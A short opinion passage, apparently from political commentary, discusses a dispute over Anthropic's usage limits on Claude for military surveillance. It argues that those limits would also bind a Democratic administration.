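Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" doesn't depend on their being left-wing. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they can't remove Amodei. But Anthropic wasn't stopping the military from buying another company's model. Its staff's politics may help explain why it insisted on limits that other suppliers gave up, though those limits would also prevent a Democratic administration from using Claude for mass surveillance of conservatives.
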